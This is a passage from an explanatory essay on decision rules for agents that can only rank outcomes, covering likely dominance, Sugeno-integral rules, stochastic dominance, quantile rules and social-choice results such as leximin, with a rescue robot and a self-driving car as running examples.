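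If the agent's ranking of actions must also be complete and its ties transitive, the agent chooses the action with the best outcome in the most plausible state. The agent considers the other states only to break ties, in order of plausibility.

(Arrow's conditions do not always count against likely dominance. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) studies groups whose members rank lotteries over at least four outcomes. On the broad domains it considers, a method can satisfy Arrow-style conditions and treat all members alike only if the members themselves prefer whichever lottery is more likely to return the better outcome.)

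With comparative possibility, the most plausible states form the oligarchy. The robot's preferences then rule out the following actions.

| Most plausible | Ruled out | Left |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | A, C | B |
| s2, or s3, or both | A, B | C |
| s1 and s3 | A | B, C |
| s1 and s2 | None | A, B, C |
| All three | None | A, B, C |

If all three states are equally plausible, one action is preferable to another only if the first dominates the second. This is the robot's original situation, where dominance gives no verdict. If a single state is the most plausible, the robot acts as if that state were certain. Waiting is never the only action left, because it isn't best in any state.

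The less plausible states matter only when the most plausible ones produce a tie. An example is the earlier pair of drugs that maximin ties, where one cures the first infection, the other relieves it, and neither does anything for the second. If the second infection is more plausible, the drugs tie there, so the doctor compares them on the first infection and prescribes the cure. Splitting a state into two equally plausible ones doesn't change the verdict, because plausibilities aren't added together.

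### The sixth egg

Dubois and colleagues use an example from Savage to illustrate the trouble. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a separate cup to check it, or throw it away. The outcomes below are ranked from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Action | The egg is fresh | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
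| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (6) | Nothing to eat (1) |
| Break it into a cup | Six-egg omelette, a cup to wash (5) | Five-egg omelette, a cup to wash (3) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, a good egg wasted (2) | Five-egg omelette (4) |

Most cooks who had doubts about the egg would use the cup, but under likely dominance the cup is never the preferred choice. A cook who follows the rule breaks the egg into the bowl if she thinks it is more likely to be fresh, and throws it away if she thinks it is more likely to be rotten. If the two are equally likely, all three actions tie. Dubois and colleagues describe the result as many days without food and a bin full of good eggs.

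With only two states, likely dominance picks whichever action does better in the more likely one. This holds even if the cook has ordinary probabilities and the egg has only a 51% chance of being fresh, so the problem doesn't come from using comparative possibility.

### Putting likelihood and value on one scale

Dubois and colleagues think another rule, which Dubois and Prade had developed earlier, looks more satisfactory. It grades states by plausibility and outcomes by value on the same scale. The cook could use the six ranks as the scale, giving a plausibility of 6 to a state that would be no surprise at all and 1 to a state that is practically impossible. At least one state must get a 6. A state's implausibility is 7 minus its plausibility.

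For each state, the cook takes the higher of two figures, the value of the outcome and the implausibility of the state. The lowest of the results is the action's score, and the cook chooses the action with the highest score. In symbols, the score of f is the minimum over all states s of

max(7 − plausibility of s, value of f in s).

A bad outcome can therefore pull the score down only as far as the implausibility of the state in which it occurs. If every state is fully plausible, the rule is the same as maximin. (There is also an optimistic version, which becomes maximax.)

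| Plausibility of fresh | Plausibility of rotten | Bowl | Cup | Throw away | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 | Bowl |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Bowl or cup |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Cup |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Cup |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Cup |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Cup or throw away |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Throw away |

The cook now uses the cup when in serious doubt and takes the bolder actions when fairly sure.

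With a common scale, the designers can also list remote disasters, such as the aftershock that changed the robot's choice under maximin, without letting them determine the choice. Suppose the robot's nine ranks are on a common scale, implausibility is 10 minus plausibility, and s1, s2 and s3 are all fully plausible. Waiting then scores 3, the east wall 2 and the west wall 1. If the designers add the aftershock, in which waiting kills everyone inside, waiting still scores 3 as long as the aftershock's plausibility is 7 or less.

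Still, the cook needs more than a ranking of outcomes and a ranking of states by plausibility. Both rankings are the same in the first three rows of the table, yet the verdict changes from the bowl to the cup, because it depends on where the cook's doubt falls among the values of the outcomes. Fargier and Perny make the same point with four outcomes, two states and a scale from 0 to 1. Action f has the best outcome in the fully plausible state and the worst in the other state, which has an implausibility of 0.5. Action g has the second-best outcome in the first state and the third-best in the other. If the outcomes have the values 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, f scores 0.4 and g scores 0.3. If the values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, f scores 0.6 and g scores 0.7. Changing the values reverses the verdict even though the outcomes keep their order and the rule never adds or multiplies values. The verdict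 is sure to stay the same only if both scales are recoded together.

The agent can connect the scales by judging whether it would rather have a given outcome for sure or a bet that yields the best outcome if some event happens and the worst if it doesn't. This resembles the von Neumann–Morgenstern method but requires no numerical odds. For the cook, though, such a bet on the egg being fresh is the same as breaking it into the bowl. To place "fresh" on the scale, the cook has to compare that gamble with each of the safer outcomes, which is a large part of what the rule was meant to settle. A designer has the same problem with the robot's gambles, though a few comparisons may cover many decisions.

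*Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin 2013, first published in 1998) gives axioms for a broader family of common-scale rules. Expected utility scores an action by an average, but these rules use a kind of median, so they are related to rules based on quantiles. Suppose a driver is considering a route that means a small delay if the road is clear and a huge one if there is a jam. The route's score is the median of the value of the small delay, the value of the huge delay, and the driver's confidence that the road is clear. The route scores the same as a certain small delay if the driver is confident, and the same as a certain huge delay if the driver has no confidence.

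Rules that use a median ignore some real improvements. Suppose the prize in a lottery changes from a trip to the seaside to a trip to the mountains, which the player likes less. If the player considers winning implausible enough, both lotteries get the same score, although the first weakly dominates the second. *Qualitative decision under uncertainty* (2005) identifies this as a general weakness of the qualitative models in artificial intelligence. The rules also violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*, under which the comparison between two actions should not depend on what they lead to in states where they have the same outcome. Likely dominance satisfies this principle and also counts improvements like the one in the lottery, when the agent's preferences are complete and no state is negligible.

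### Two requirements in one axiom

Fargier and Perny call the consequences of their axiom rather negative, and consider several ways to avoid them. One is to let the agent rank outcomes differently in different states, but the problem of combining the states' rankings remains. Another is to require only that strict preferences never form a cycle, but then some state must have an absolute veto. The agent could also require transitivity only for actions it can perform. That doesn't help if these include every way of assigning three outcomes to three states. The robot's table is far smaller, and none of the probabilities it could give to s1, s2 and s3 produce a cycle there, but its designers would face the problem if they used likely dominance as a general policy.

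They find it most natural to escape the problem by weakening ordinal invariance, which they describe as very demanding. They concede that it combines two requirements. The first is that the agent must use only the order of the outcomes. The second, a form of independence from irrelevant alternatives, is that the agent may compare each action's outcome in a given state only with the other action's outcome in that state.

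An agent with only a ranking need not accept the second requirement. The robot's designers know that the worst outcome of waiting is better than the worst outcome of either wall. They also know that the step from 1 to 3 is larger than the step from 2 to 3, because it includes that step. Likely dominance uses neither fact. *On some ordinal models for decision making under uncertainty* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2005) gives a general model in which an agent compares two actions by judging the difference between their outcomes in each state and then combining these judgments. Expected utility fits this model and can distinguish many sizes of difference. Likely dominance is the special case that distinguishes only better, equal and worse. The uniqueness theorem therefore shows what follows from treating all improvements alike, which is a stronger assumption than having no cardinal values.

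Dubois and colleagues asked whether a rule without a common scale could be reasonably cautious and still reach a decision. Such a rule can if the agent drops independence. Fargier and Perny suggest choosing a reference outcome and preferring the action that is more likely to do at least as well as that outcome. When the states are equally likely, the robot's choice depends on which reference outcome is used.

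| Reference outcome | States in which A reaches it | B | C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | A |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | B or C |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |

With outcome 3 as the reference, the robot waits, an action that likely dominance never lets it prefer. The agent's preferences cannot cycle as long as the likelihood ranking is transitive, because the agent judges each action by a single event. Designers may also have a good reason for their reference outcome, such as that nobody dies in outcome 3 or anything better. That reason cannot come from the ranking of outcomes, and any of the three actions can win, depending on which outcome is the reference.

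Rolland later developed such rules for choices between options with several attributes, which can be treated as states, and found the only form the rules can take when preferences depend on how attributes compare with reference levels. Bouyssou and Marchant's *Multiattribute preference models with reference points* shows that with one reference point the ranking can be complete and transitive, but coarse. Each attribute either reaches the reference level or doesn't, so three attributes give at most eight levels of preference. They also prove that these models are a special case of those based on the Sugeno integral, the formula behind the common-scale rules.

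Fargier and Perny's other suggestion uses every outcome as a reference, so there is no need to choose one. One action is at least as good as another if, for every outcome on the list, it is at least as likely to lead to that outcome or a better one. This rule correctly ranks the doctor's three drugs as equally good. But it cannot compare any two of the robot's actions when the states are equally likely. Waiting is the most likely to reach outcome 3, the west wall is the most likely to reach outcome 7, and only the east wall can reach outcome 9.

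## Adding some information about likelihood

Fargier and Perny's last suggestion, which uses every outcome as a reference, is what economists and statisticians call *first-order stochastic dominance*. One action stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to lead to that outcome or a better one, and for at least one outcome it is strictly more likely to do so. The agent needs probabilities for the states but only a ranking of the outcomes.

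Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, illustrates the test with two tickets on a fair coin flip. The first pays $1 on heads, the second pays $2 on tails, and otherwise they pay nothing. Neither ticket dominates the other state by state, because each pays only when the other doesn't. But both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, and only the second can pay $2, so the second stochastically dominates the first.

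The case for following the test is strong. If it doesn't matter which of two equally likely states an outcome occurs in, we can swap the second ticket's payoffs between heads and tails. The second ticket then dominates the first in the ordinary sense, paying $2 on heads where the first pays $1. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed normative theory in philosophy or economics that violates stochastic dominance.

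Likely dominance violates stochastic dominance. The doctor's drugs P and R offer the same chances of a cure, of relief and of no effect, although R turns out better for two of the three infections. If a new version of P gives slightly better relief, the new version stochastically dominates R, yet likely dominance still ranks R higher. A doctor who cares what happens to the patient, and not which infection it happens under, should follow stochastic dominance.

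### Why the numbers stop mattering

Stochastic dominance identifies exactly the comparisons in which expected utility gives the same verdict under every order-preserving recoding. To prove this, number the outcomes from 1 (worst) to n (best), and let u be any utility that respects the ranking. The utility of an outcome is u(1) plus all the steps up to that outcome, so an action's expected utility is

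u(1) + the sum over k from 2 to n of [u(k) − u(k − 1)] × (chance of outcome k or better).

The difference in expected utility between actions f and g is therefore the sum, over all k, of the step up to k multiplied by the difference between their chances of reaching k. Every step is positive. If f stochastically dominates g, no term is negative and at least one is positive, so f has the higher expected utility whatever the sizes of the steps.

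If f doesn't dominate g, either they give every outcome the same chance, and so have equal expected utility, or g has a better chance of yielding some outcome k or better. In the second case, we can set the step in utility up to k at 1 and make all the other steps so small that together they cannot outweigh g's advantage at k. Then g has the higher expected utility.

If two actions give the outcomes different chances and neither action stochastically dominates the other, a designer can always reverse the expected-utility verdict by renumbering the outcomes without changing their ranking. Stochastic dominance gives no verdict in these cases for the same reason that the expected-utility verdict depends on arbitrary numbers.

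### What probabilities do for the robot

When the states are equally likely, we can apply the test by sorting each action's outcomes and comparing them position by position. The robot's sorted lists are 3, 4, 5 for A; 2, 6, 9 for B; and 1, 7, 8 for C. No list is at least as good as another in all three positions, which is why we could not use the test to compare the robot's actions.

Other probabilities can rule out the west wall. If s1 has a probability of at least 1/2, the east wall has at least a 50% chance of the best outcome, and the west wall has at least a 50% chance of the worst. The east wall then stochastically dominates the west wall, even though it does worse in both other states. Likely dominance also switches from the west wall to the east wall when the probability of s1 reaches 1/2, but stochastic dominance gives no verdict below 1/2.

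As long as all three states are possible, no set of probabilities can settle the whole choice by itself. Waiting guarantees outcome 3, which neither wall does, and only the east wall can lead to outcome 9. Even a robot that knew the exact probabilities would need to know something about how much better one outcome is than another.

It might not need to know much. Suppose the states are equally likely, and the designers judge that the gap between outcomes 2 and 3 is at least twice as large as the gap between outcomes 4 and 9. Waiting then has the highest expected utility, whatever the other gaps are. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin study agents whose preferences are partly ordinal and partly cardinal, as here, and whose probabilities may be imprecise. They provide algorithms for checking which actions remain admissible.

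### Moral theories that only rank

Tarsney sees the test as an advantage for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct, because some theories may only rank the options. In his example, one option has a 70% chance of the middle rank and a 30% chance of the lowest, while another has the same chance of the middle rank but a 30% chance of the highest. Expected value is undefined here, but the second option stochastically dominates the first. The test also works for some outcomes that cannot be compared. If *a* and *b* are incomparable, an even chance of a slightly improved *a* or a slightly improved *b* still dominates an even chance of the originals.

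The example assumes that all the ranks are on one list. If each theory has its own list, someone has to decide whether the best option according to one theory is as good as the best according to another. Even if equal ranks are treated as equally good, the test may rule out few options. Suppose Julia, the judge with a crowd outside the court, treats first, second and third place as equivalent across her three theories. A retrial then stochastically dominates acquittal. It is certain to be at least second-best, while acquittal has a 65% chance of that, and it has a 34% chance of being best, compared with 31% for acquittal. But the test doesn't exclude conviction, which has a 65% chance of being worst, because conviction also has the highest chance of being best, at 35%.

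Tarsney proposes that an option is permissible unless another option stochastically dominates it. This resembles the permissive reading of Börgers's test, and it seems to allow too much. For example, it permits choosing a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000.

### Uncertainty about everything else

Tarsney answers that an agent is usually also uncertain about how much value there is in the rest of the world. Suppose a rescuer can do nothing, or take a gamble with equal chances of saving two lives and causing one death. Taken alone, neither option dominates, because the gamble could save two lives but could also cause a death. Now suppose the rescuer cares about the total value in the world, measured in lives, and doesn't know how much of it exists independently of this choice.

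For any total x, the gamble helps reach x if the rest of the world falls short by two or less and the gamble succeeds. It prevents reaching x if the rest of the world reaches x with less than one to spare and the gamble fails. The first range is twice as wide as the second. If the rescuer's probabilities for the background total are spread out enough that they never differ by more than a factor of two within a span of three lives, the gamble improves the chance of reaching every total, so it stochastically dominates doing nothing.

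Tarsney proves that this happens for any option with a higher expected value if the background uncertainty is wide enough and very large or very small totals do not become improbable too quickly. In one calculation, the rescuer is 95% confident that the background total lies within 500 lives of its central value. The gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people. It has a positive expected value if the chance of saving them is above 25%, and dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%.

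If success would save 2,000 people instead, the two thresholds are 0.025% and about 0.3%. The rescuer may therefore decline some long shots that maximising expected value would require.

It seems odd that our decisions should depend on beings in distant galaxies whom we cannot affect. Tarsney replies with a case about Methuselah, the only sentient being in his universe, who chooses between 100 years of happy life and a 10% chance of 1,500 years. Either choice seems reasonable. Then he learns that a box will afterwards add or subtract a random and possibly enormous number of years. The gamble now gives him a better chance of reaching any total he might care about, including 100 years, so he no longer has a reason to choose the 100 years.

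This argument adds lives and years, so it may not apply to an agent with only a ranking. Tarsney says the argument doesn't require cardinal values at the start. The agent must rank combinations of a local result and a background, and if these rankings satisfy certain conditions, we can represent the value of each combination as a sum. But those conditions also fix the relative sizes of the gaps in value between outcomes, so they are another way of measuring cardinal value, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries. The robot's designers would have to judge, for instance, whether moving from outcome 2 to outcome 3 in this building would make up for one more death in an unrelated accident.

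A ranking of nine outcomes contains no such judgments, and it is consistent with views on which background uncertainty changes nothing. On one such view, the outcome in the building always takes priority and the rest of the world only breaks ties. One action can then dominate another overall only if, for each of the nine outcomes, it has at least as high a chance of producing that outcome or a better one, so background uncertainty creates no new cases of dominance between the robot's actions.

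If the designers do accept a sum, the verdict again depends on the numbers. With equally likely states and enough background uncertainty, waiting dominates with the low-gap numbers, the east wall dominates with the ranks, and the west wall dominates with the high-gap numbers. Tarsney's result therefore strengthens the case for maximising expected value when cardinal values exist, but it can't replace those values.

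### Comparing actions at one point

Another way to get a verdict is to compare actions at a single point in their sorted outcomes. The economist Charles Manski proposed such *quantile* rules in 1988. The agent lines up each action's outcomes from worst to best, giving each outcome a length equal to its probability. The agent then picks one point τ between 0 and 1 and chooses the action with the best outcome at that point. The reference-outcome rule instead compares the actions' chances of reaching a fixed outcome.

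*Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) points out that maximin (τ = 0) and maximax (τ = 1) are the two extreme cases. The median is at τ = 1/2. For the robot with equally likely states, the results are as follows.

| Part of the line | A | B | C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 3 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Middle third, including the median | 4 | 6 | 7 | C |
| Top third | 5 | 9 | 8 | B |

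*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) notes that a quantile ranking stays the same if the numbers assigned to outcomes change but their order doesn't. Splitting a state into parts doesn't change the ranking either, as long as the parts' probabilities add up to that of the original state. Each quantile rule therefore gives the robot a definite verdict using only the ranking of outcomes and the probabilities. But each of the three actions ranks first for some value of τ, so the designers still have to choose τ.

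They cannot easily avoid this by using a different kind of score. *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions* (Chambers 2009) shows that quantiles are the only scores that meet three conditions. Recoding the outcomes must recode the score in the same way, a prospect that stochastically dominates another must not score lower than it, and the score must satisfy a continuity condition. *One axiom to rule them all* (Fadina, Liu and Wang 2022) proves that a slightly stronger version of the first condition is enough on its own.

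For example, waiting has three equally likely outcomes, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a rule gave it a score of 3.7. We could recode the scale in a way that changes 3.7 but not 3, 4 or 5. The score would then have to change even though the outcomes hadn't, which is a contradiction. So the score must be one of the three outcomes. Suppose it is the middle one. Recoding 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 7 and 8 turns waiting's outcomes into the west wall's, so the west wall's score must also be its middle outcome. The rule must therefore use the same position for every action with three different, equally likely outcomes.

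Requiring the score to follow every recoding is stricter than requiring that recoding never change the choice. Recoding never changes the choice under leximin, for example, but leximin doesn't reduce an action to a single outcome.

Rostek starts from the agent's choices instead of a score. Under her central axiom, every action has a *pivotal* event, on which it has a single outcome. Changes to the action's other outcomes don't matter unless one goes from worse than the pivotal outcome to better, or the reverse. Under the median rule, for example, improving the west wall's worst outcome from 1 to 6 would not make it more attractive. Together with four other axioms, this implies that the agent follows a quantile rule with one fixed τ. The agent's choices also reveal a unique set of probabilities if τ is strictly between 0 and 1 and the states can be divided endlessly, but the robot's three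 states can't be divided this way.

Rostek interprets τ as an attitude to risk, where a lower τ means more aversion to bad outcomes. A low τ above zero avoids maximin's problem with the freak aftershock. If the designers give the aftershock a probability of 1% and divide the remaining 99% equally among the original states, a robot with τ at 0.05 still waits.

The same feature can hide serious risks. With τ at 0.05, a 4% chance of killing everyone doesn't affect the verdict, and the median rule ignores much larger risks. Under the median rule, as under likely dominance, Jill should prescribe drug B if she thinks B is even slightly more likely than C to be the cure. Rostek herself advises against quantile rules where the spread of outcomes matters, as it surely does here.

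*Static and Dynamic Quantile Preferences* extends the quantile model (2019) to a series of decisions by adding the utility of the current period to the discounted value of what follows. The result again depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, because recoding the utility of each period can change which sum is larger.

### Knowing only which states are more likely

Exact probabilities are often unavailable too. In *Analysis of Decisions with Incomplete Knowledge of Probabilities*, Fishburn (1965) asked how far an agent can order the expected utilities of its options when it knows only inequalities or bounds on the probabilities. He assumed that agents have utilities, but we can combine his approach with stochastic dominance to get a test for agents who can only rank outcomes from best to worst and states by likelihood.

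Suppose there are three states with probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃. Any such probabilities are a weighted average of three simple cases: the first state is certain, the first two are equally likely, or all three are equally likely. The weights are p₁ − p₂, 2(p₂ − p₃) and 3p₃, which add up to 1. An action's chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome is the same weighted average of its chances in the three cases. So if one action's chance is at least as high as another's for every outcome in all three cases, it is at least as high for every set of probabilities in that order. This condition is also necessary, because the three cases are themselves consistent with the order. With more states, the agent checks the case where the first state is certain, the case where the first two are equally likely, the case where the first three are, and so on.

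This settles some choices that dominance cannot. Suppose the doctor must choose between a drug that cures only the second infection, (1, 3), and one that relieves only the first, (2, 1), and knows that the second infection is at least as likely as the first. If the patient certainly has the second infection, the drug that cures gives 3 and the drug that relieves gives 1. If both infections are equally likely, the sorted outcomes are 1, 3 for the drug that cures and 1, 2 for the drug that relieves. The drug that cures is better in both cases, so the doctor should prescribe it, whatever the exact probabilities and however much better a cure is than relief.

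If the first infection is more likely, the order settles nothing. The drug that relieves is better if the patient certainly has the first infection, while the drug that cures is better if the infections are equally likely. The drug that cures has the higher expected utility exactly when

p₂ / p₁ > [u(2) − u(1)] / [u(3) − u(1)].

The doctor knows that both ratios lie between 0 and 1, but not which is larger.

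How the doctor lists the states matters here too. Suppose the doctor lists the two strains of the first infection separately, and knows only that the second infection is more likely than either strain. The two strains together could be more likely than the second infection, so the doctor can no longer be sure that the drug that cures is better.

Ranking the states by likelihood never helps in the robot's case. Every order allows the three probabilities to be equal or almost equal, and with equal probabilities each action can have the highest expected utility on some numbering. The designers can exclude the west wall only with a stronger judgment, for example that s1 is at least as likely as s2 and s3 combined. According to *Decision theory, strict ranking of probabilities, and statistical dominance*, which extends Fishburn's analysis to strict rankings, strict dominance is often impossible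 to establish in practice.

### How often a ranking leads to the right choice

An agent could accept a rule that is sometimes wrong if it usually selects the option the agent would choose with full information. Researchers test such rules on options with several attributes, where an attribute's weight plays the role of a state's probability. *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information* (Sarabando and Dias, 2009) compares several rules for agents who can only rank the weights. One rule replaces the ranking with *rank-order-centroid* weights, which are the average of the simple cases above. For three states, these weights are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18. The paper also examines two rules that relax dominance by allowing a small tolerance.

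In a further Monte Carlo study, Sarabando and Dias assume the agent has only rankings of both the weights and the values, which is closer to the robot's position. They conclude that their new rules are a good approximation, and give guidance on shortlisting options without losing the best one.

Centroid weights add information that the ranking doesn't contain. If the designers knew only that s1 was the most likely state, the weights would give it a probability of about 61%. That is enough for the east wall to dominate the west wall, a result the ranking alone does not imply.

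If we assume a distribution for the true values in the robot's table, we can calculate exactly how often a rule would succeed. Suppose the states are equally likely, and the true values of the nine outcomes are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and then sorted. The east wall has the highest expected utility in 73% of draws, the west wall in 25% and waiting in 2%. Using the ranks as values selects the east wall, so this rule would give the right answer about three times in four.

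But this success rate depends heavily on how the values are drawn. If the step from outcome 2 to outcome 3 is ten times as large in every draw, waiting becomes the best action in 56% of draws. The ranking is the same in both calculations, so the designers can't tell from it which success rate to expect.

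## Choices that affect or depend on other people

The rescue robot's designers ranked all nine outcomes on one list, so they had already decided how to weigh one person's injury against another person's death. Often an agent knows only how good each outcome is for each person and has to work out the overall ranking from that.

In the standard framework for this problem, which the economist Amartya Sen introduced in 1970, a rule takes a table with a number for every person in every outcome and returns a ranking of the outcomes. The numbers could measure happiness, health, or the opportunities a person has. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (D'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) reviews what such rules can do with different kinds of information.

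### What each rule has to compare

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug that Ann and Ben both need. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total well-being, has to know whether Ann would gain more from it than Ben. Maximin can also apply to people instead of states. It then selects the outcome where the worst-off person is as well off as possible, so the dose goes to whoever would be worse off without it.

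Utilitarianism requires comparing people's gains in well-being, while maximin requires comparing their levels. Neither comparison implies the other, since Ann could be much sicker than Ben and still respond less to the drug. Kenneth Arrow called judgments about levels *extended sympathy*, because they involve asking whether it is better to be oneself in one situation or someone else in another.

Sen and later writers describe each kind of information by the recodings that leave it unchanged, just as they would describe ordinal and cardinal values for a single agent.

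| What the agent can compare | Recodings that change nothing | Rules that pass the recoding test |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own outcomes | A separate order-preserving recoding for each person | Majority vote, Borda |
| Levels, also between people | The same order-preserving recoding for everyone | Maximin, leximin, leximax |
| Gains and losses between people | u′ = aᵢ + b·u, with a separate aᵢ for each person i and the same positive b | Utilitarian sum |
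| Levels, gains and losses between people | u′ = a + b·u, with the same a and positive b for everyone | All of the above |

Comparing levels between people adds a lot of information. With two people, three outcomes and no ties, there are 36 possible tables if each person's outcomes are ranked separately, and 720 if all six entries are ranked in one list.

A utilitarian sometimes needs more than a ranking of gains and losses. The ranking is enough for Ann and Ben, because there is only one gain to compare with another, but d'Aspremont and Gevers give an example with three people where it isn't. Suppose one way of sharing a treatment brings three patients to a health level of 4 each, and another leaves them at 1, 2 and 8.5. The totals are 12 and 11.5, so the utilitarian prefers equal sharing. If the last patient's level were 10 instead of 8.5, the second total would be 13 and the utilitarian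 would prefer unequal sharing. Yet the order of all the gaps between levels is the same in both versions. The ranking only compares single gaps, while the utilitarian has to know whether one patient's gain is larger than the other two patients' losses added together.

### Without comparisons between people

If the agent knows only how each person ranks the outcomes, Arrow's theorem applies in its original form, with people instead of states as the voters. A short argument with two people shows the problem. Assume the rule's ranking of two outcomes depends only on who prefers which. Ann ranks three outcomes Z, X, Y from best to worst, and Ben ranks them Y, Z, X. Ann prefers both X and Z to Y, while Ben prefers Y to both.

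If the rule treats every conflict between Ann and Ben as a tie, X and Z both tie with Y, so by transitivity they tie with each other. But Ann and Ben both prefer Z to X, so a rule that follows unanimous preferences must rank Z above X. The rule therefore has to favor one of them when they conflict. Since it uses no information about who has more at stake, it has to favor the same person in every conflict, however little that person stands to gain. D'Aspremont and Gevers suggest that this inability to treat people alike may justify rejecting Arrow's restriction on information.

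The Borda rule avoids dictatorship by letting the ranking of two outcomes depend on other outcomes. D'Aspremont and Gevers think it may be a decent way to vote but is unacceptable for judging whether outcomes are fair. They imagine three selfish people with equal claims to a cake. In every available division, the first person gets less than a third and the other two split the rest evenly.

| Division (%) | First person's points | Second | Third | Total |
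|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 35, 35 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 20, 40, 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 10, 45, 45 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Divisions rank higher when the poorest person gets less, and majority voting gives the same ranking. Neither method takes into account that this person already has the smallest share.

*Relative utilitarianism* puts everyone's values on a common scale, with 0 for each person's worst outcome and 1 for their best, and then adds them up. It requires cardinal values for each person, but no information about how one person's values compare with another's. Arrow objected that adding an outcome everyone considers worst could change which outcome comes first. Variance voting has the same weakness in the doomsday button example.

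### Why comparable levels lead to leximin

Suppose now that the agent can compare different people's levels of well-being but not their gains and losses. D'Aspremont and Gevers present a theorem, based on a 1977 result by Robert Deschamps and Gevers, about rules that rank outcomes completely and transitively, consider only how well off each person is, and meet three further conditions.

- If an outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody, it ranks higher.
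- People who are equally well off in two outcomes have no influence on how the rule ranks them.
- A weak symmetry condition holds, which ensures that no one's interests always prevail over another person's.

With three or more people, only leximin and leximax satisfy all these conditions. One further equality condition is enough to exclude leximax, which gives priority to the best-off person. In at least one conflict between two people, where one is worse off than the other in both outcomes, the rule must rank the outcome that is better for the worse-off person at least as high as the other outcome.

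One choice in favor of the worse-off person settles every case with the same order of levels, because the rule uses only that order. Suppose it ranks levels of 2 and 9 for two people above levels of 1 and 10. It must then also rank 2 and 3 above 1 and 1,000, because the order is the same, even though the better-off person now drops from 1,000 to 3 so that the other can rise from 1 to 2. Maskin's argument about cautious choices turned one choice into a policy in much the same way.

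The number of people who lose doesn't matter either. Suppose three people are at levels 1, 9 and 9. The rule ranks 2, 4 and 9 above this, since only the first two people are affected and the worse-off one gains. It ranks 3, 4 and 4 above 2, 4 and 9 for the same reason, since only the first and third people are affected and the first is worse off and gains. By transitivity, it ranks 3, 4 and 4 above 1, 9 and 9. The same argument works if a thousand people lose instead of two, but it takes more steps.

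Critics object to this absolute priority for the worst-off. Anyone who agrees has to reject one of the conditions or obtain more information. If the agent can compare gains and losses as well as levels, the same three conditions also allow a sum, which may give people different positive weights. Adding *continuity*, the requirement that very small changes in people's levels cannot abruptly reverse a strict preference, excludes leximin and leximax and leaves the weighted sum. If the agent can compare gains and losses but not levels, the three conditions allow only sums, even without continuity, though another rule may break ties.

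### Choosing without knowing who one will be

Rawls defended a maximin criterion for social institutions by asking what people would agree to behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own place in society. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend utilitarianism. In *The ignorant observer*, Gajdos and Kandil (2007) ask whether impartiality is enough to choose between the two.

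Harsanyi's observer assumes an equal chance of being each person and maximises expected utility, which equals the group's average utility. Rawls's observer refuses to assign such chances and judges each outcome by its worst position. Gajdos and Kandil argue that neither the neutrality towards uncertainty that Harsanyi assumes nor the extreme aversion that Rawls assumes follows from being rational or impartial.

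They represent ignorance by the set of all possible probabilities of being each person, and derive a rule that scores an outcome by

θ × (lowest utility) + (1 − θ) × (average utility).

Setting θ at 1 gives Rawls's criterion and setting it at 0 gives Harsanyi's. Gajdos and Kandil favour something in between. If the three patients' health levels are utilities on the right scale, equal sharing scores 4 for every θ, while levels of 1, 2 and 10 score 4⅓ − 3⅓θ, so equal sharing wins when θ is above 0.1. But comparing the scores requires cardinal utilities that are comparable between people, which Gajdos and Kandil obtain by giving everyone's utilities the same range. As with Hurwicz's weight α, a designer who had settled on θ would still need numerical utilities.

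### When chance affects several people

Uncertainty about outcomes adds another complication. D'Aspremont and Gevers discuss an example that the economist Peter Diamond devised in 1967 and Ben-Porath and colleagues later developed. In it, a fair coin toss determines whether each of two identical twins receives a benefit.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Favour one twin | First twin benefits | First twin benefits |
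| Toss for it | First twin benefits | Second twin benefits |
| Common fate | Both benefit | Neither benefits |

The expected number of benefits is the same in each case, but many people prefer the common fate to tossing a coin for the benefit, because the common fate keeps the twins equal. They also prefer tossing a coin to favouring one twin, because the toss gives both a chance.

An agent that applies leximin to both people and states has to decide which to consider first, and the verdict can depend on that order even when the ranking of results stays the same. If the agent starts with each twin's worst result, favouring one twin guarantees that twin a benefit, while the other two options guarantee neither twin a benefit, so leximin selects favouring one twin. If the agent starts with the worst-off twin in each state, only the common fate ever leaves that twin with a benefit, so leximin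 selects the common fate.

D'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that either order alone can produce the ranking many people find right. They think averaging the two approaches, as Ben-Porath and colleagues propose, is reasonable, but averaging requires cardinal values.

### Rawls's rule in a self-driving car

The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed applying Rawls's criterion to self-driving cars that cannot avoid a collision. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post, describes his original procedure. The car needs a list of the people at risk, the actions it can take, and each person's probability of survival under each action. It then applies a form of leximin to these probabilities. If the lowest figures tie, it sets them aside and compares the next-lowest. If the actions tie on every figure, it chooses between them at random.

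In the post's example, a car with one passenger comes upon four pedestrians. It can slow down and hit them, or swerve into a wall.

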